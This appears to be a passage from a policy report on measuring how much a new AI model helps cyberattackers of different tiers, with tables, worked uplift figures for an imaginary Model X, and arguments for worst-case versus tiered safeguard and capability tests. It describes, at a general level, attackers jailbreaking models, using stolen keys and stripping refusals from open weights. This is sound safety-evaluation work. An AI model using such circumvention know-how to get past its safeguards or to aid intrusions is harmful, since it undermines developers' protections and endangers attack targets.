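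In the example above, the expected loss is $27.9 million if *g* is 10% and $59.1 million if it is 90%. Murray and colleagues left the term out because even leading models were easy enough to jailbreak that determined attackers could use most of the models' abilities. That simplification was reasonable in 2025 but is less so for a model as well protected as Fable 5.

### A model condition for each tier

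The scheme below applies to a new closed model. It is this report's own synthesis of the evidence on access, cost and elicitation, and no developer or government institute is known to use it.

| Tier | Likely access | Condition to test | Elicitation budget | Comparison without the new model | What the result cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 to OC2 | The public version, through an ordinary account, a stolen key or a reseller | The public version with all safeguards on, using known jailbreaks and false pretexts | Up to $10,000 of tokens, public agent software, no expert help | The best open-weight model that a host offers | What happens once somebody shares a better jailbreak |
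| OC3 | The same, with many accounts and perhaps a front company | The public version under weeks of skilled attack, then the same model with its filters off | Up to $100,000 of tokens, custom software, skilled operators | An altered open-weight model, with the group's own tools and staff | What a group with an accomplice at the developer could do |
| OC4 to OC5 | Anything from an ordinary account to the weights | A helpful-only version with further training in attacks, working with experts | Several budgets, up to the most that testers can afford, plus fine-tuning | The state's own staff and exploits, with the best model it already has | Whether the state has the weights, or the most it could gain |

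The $10,000 in the first row is the entire budget of an OC2 operation. This limit is deliberately generous, to allow for stolen keys. The $100,000 in the second row is a tenth of an OC3 budget.

For the state row, testers can use Zhang's idea of giving the model the parts of a task that the attacker would already have solved. For example, a test for an intelligence service could start with a half-finished exploit. Most testers will have to guess at the comparison because they don't know which exploits or private models a state has. An altered open-weight model run by experts is a practical substitute.

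The comparisons in the table can hide a slow increase in risk. Suppose five successive models each raise criminals' success rate by 4 percentage points. The total increase is 20 points, but no single release would cross a 5-point threshold. Stelling and colleagues similarly warn that companies could weaken their standards together if each judges its risk relative to its competitors'. Testers should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed baseline from before attackers had useful AI.

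Google uses both kinds of comparison. It defines its thresholds against a world without generative AI, but when deciding whether to release a model, it also considers what other public models can do.

### An imaginary model in all three rows

Suppose a company is about to release a closed model, Model X. An attacker succeeds at rate *b* with existing tools and at rate *q* with X after getting past its safeguards. If the attacker gets past them in a share *g* of attacks and uses existing tools in the rest, the uplift from X is *g*(*q* − *b*).

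| Attacker | *b* | *q* | *g* | Uplift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 to OC2 | 20% | 35% | 10% | 1.5 |
| OC3 | 45% | 65% | 25% | 5 |
| OC4 to OC5, with the weights | 40% | 60% | 100% | 20 |

The testers who play amateurs use public software and jailbreaks already in circulation. When X's safeguards work, these testers break into 14% of the simulated networks, compared with 20% when they use a free model. An amateur who can't get past the safeguards would therefore use the free model instead. One in ten does get past them, so the average gain from X over the free model is 1.5 points.

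The OC3 testers are professionals with several weeks to work on jailbreaks and open new accounts. They can use X for a quarter of their attacks before the company bans them.

The testers choose better-defended networks for the state, so its success rates are lower than the gang's. They train a helpful-only version of X to attack and give it some half-finished exploits. The success rate rises by 20 points for a state that has stolen the weights, but by only 5 for one that has to rely on commercial accounts and gets past the safeguards as often as the gang. The tests can't show which of these situations a particular country is in.

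Based on these figures, the company could reasonably argue for selling X with its safeguards on, and it would also have strong reasons to protect the weights.

### One worst-case test, or one for each tier?

The simplest policy is to remove the safeguards, have experts get as much out of the model as they can, and apply the result to every type of attacker. A company then has one score to compare with one threshold, rather than three scores from which it can emphasise whichever looks best. This is a serious worry because when Stelling and colleagues assessed how well companies had defined the risk they would accept, every company scored below 25%.

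Attackers also move between tiers. An amateur can buy a jailbreak that an expert found, and a thief can steal an approved user's session. In the example, a good public jailbreak might raise the amateurs' *g* from 10% to 90%. Their uplift would then rise from 1.5 to 13.5 points without any change to the model, and a company relying on the first figure would badly underestimate it.

But a worst-case test can greatly exaggerate what criminals gain. Suppose that experts with an unprotected copy of X break into 65% of the ordinary networks, and that amateurs without any AI break into 5%. Subtracting one from the other would give an uplift of 60 percentage points, forty times the amateurs' actual gain. The company might then keep X from security teams that need it, while criminals kept using a free model.

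A worst-case test can also understate the risk from states. OpenAI treats the results of a one-time effort to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may do with it later. A test that leaves out further training of the model and expert help isn't a worst case, at least for a state.

Cost is a weaker objection to tiered tests than it seems. Testers can reuse long runs for the tiers with smaller token budgets. The main expense is skilled people to attack the safeguards and take part in trials. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic uplift study of OC5 hackers attacking espionage targets, so the state row will depend on expert judgement whichever policy testers choose.

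A tiered result also goes out of date. If the capability lag stays at four to seven months, criminals will soon be able to download a model about as good as X. A worst-case test of X shows in advance what they could do then. The uplift of 1.5 points is still the better guide to the effect of releasing X now, but it would be a poor guide to the following year.

The best compromise is to start with a demanding test of the model without safeguards. If the model does no better than the best free model on the attacks criminals carry out, criminals have little to gain from it, and the developer can skip most of the tests for the lower tiers. If it does much better, the developer should test the safeguards against both amateur and professional attackers.

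Training the model for attacks is worth the expense when the developer is deciding how well to guard the weights or whether to publish them. The developer should also commit in advance to which test result it will use to answer each question.

### Tests of capability and tests of safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do with no restrictions. A safeguard test measures how much time, money and skill an attacker needs to get past the safeguards, how long the access lasts, and how much ability the model keeps after a jailbreak. A single score, such as the amateurs' 14% with X's safeguards on, can't separate the model's capability from the strength of its safeguards.

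Google assesses these questions separately. It first assesses *inherent risk*, the risk from a model's abilities without safeguards. If a model reaches a threshold, Google then assesses the *residual risk* that remains with safeguards in place. In that second assessment, Google can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will offer the model and how often people have misused similar models. For misuse, Google requires an acceptable result only before it releases a model outside the company.

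A safeguard test therefore mainly informs decisions about the public version, such as whether to sell it, which filters to add and how closely to watch accounts. The developer has to repeat the test whenever someone finds a better jailbreak. For a vetted access programme, the developer should test the version that approved users will get and check how easily an impostor could join.

A capability test informs decisions about the model itself, including how well to protect the weights and whether the model is safe to keep developing. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

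In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which was not yet on sale. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published later that month, cites this finding and the break-in at Hugging Face as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. OpenAI would have learned little about the risks during training from testing whether customers could jailbreak Astra.

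### Why the safeguarded version says little about open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, almost no serious attacker is limited to the safeguarded version, because even an amateur can download a copy with the refusals removed or look for a host that offers one.

A safeguard test is still somewhat useful if the developer launches its own service before publishing the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but the result no longer applies once the weights are public.

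Suppose another company publishes an open-weight model equal to X five months after X's release. Nearly every attacker can now get a version without refusals, so *g* is close to 100% in all three rows. Testers who left the model's refusals in place might still find that amateurs succeed only 14% of the time. Compared with the older free model, amateurs gain about 15 points, ten times their gain from X, and the ransomware group gains about 20, four times its gain from X. A state that had already stolen X gains nothing.

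X's safeguards now protect much less, because an attacker they stop can use the free model instead. The company that sells X might find that X's uplift has fallen to zero for every tier, even though attackers are more dangerous than before.

The case for a single demanding test is much stronger for an open-weight release, because attackers can get much the same models even though they still differ in skill and money. The developer should remove the model's refusals, train it for attacks and compare it with the best open-weight model already available. The developer should also allow for better agent software and cheaper computing over the following months.

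Zhang finds that the developers who describe attackers in the most detail mainly make closed models. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published very little about which attackers they consider.
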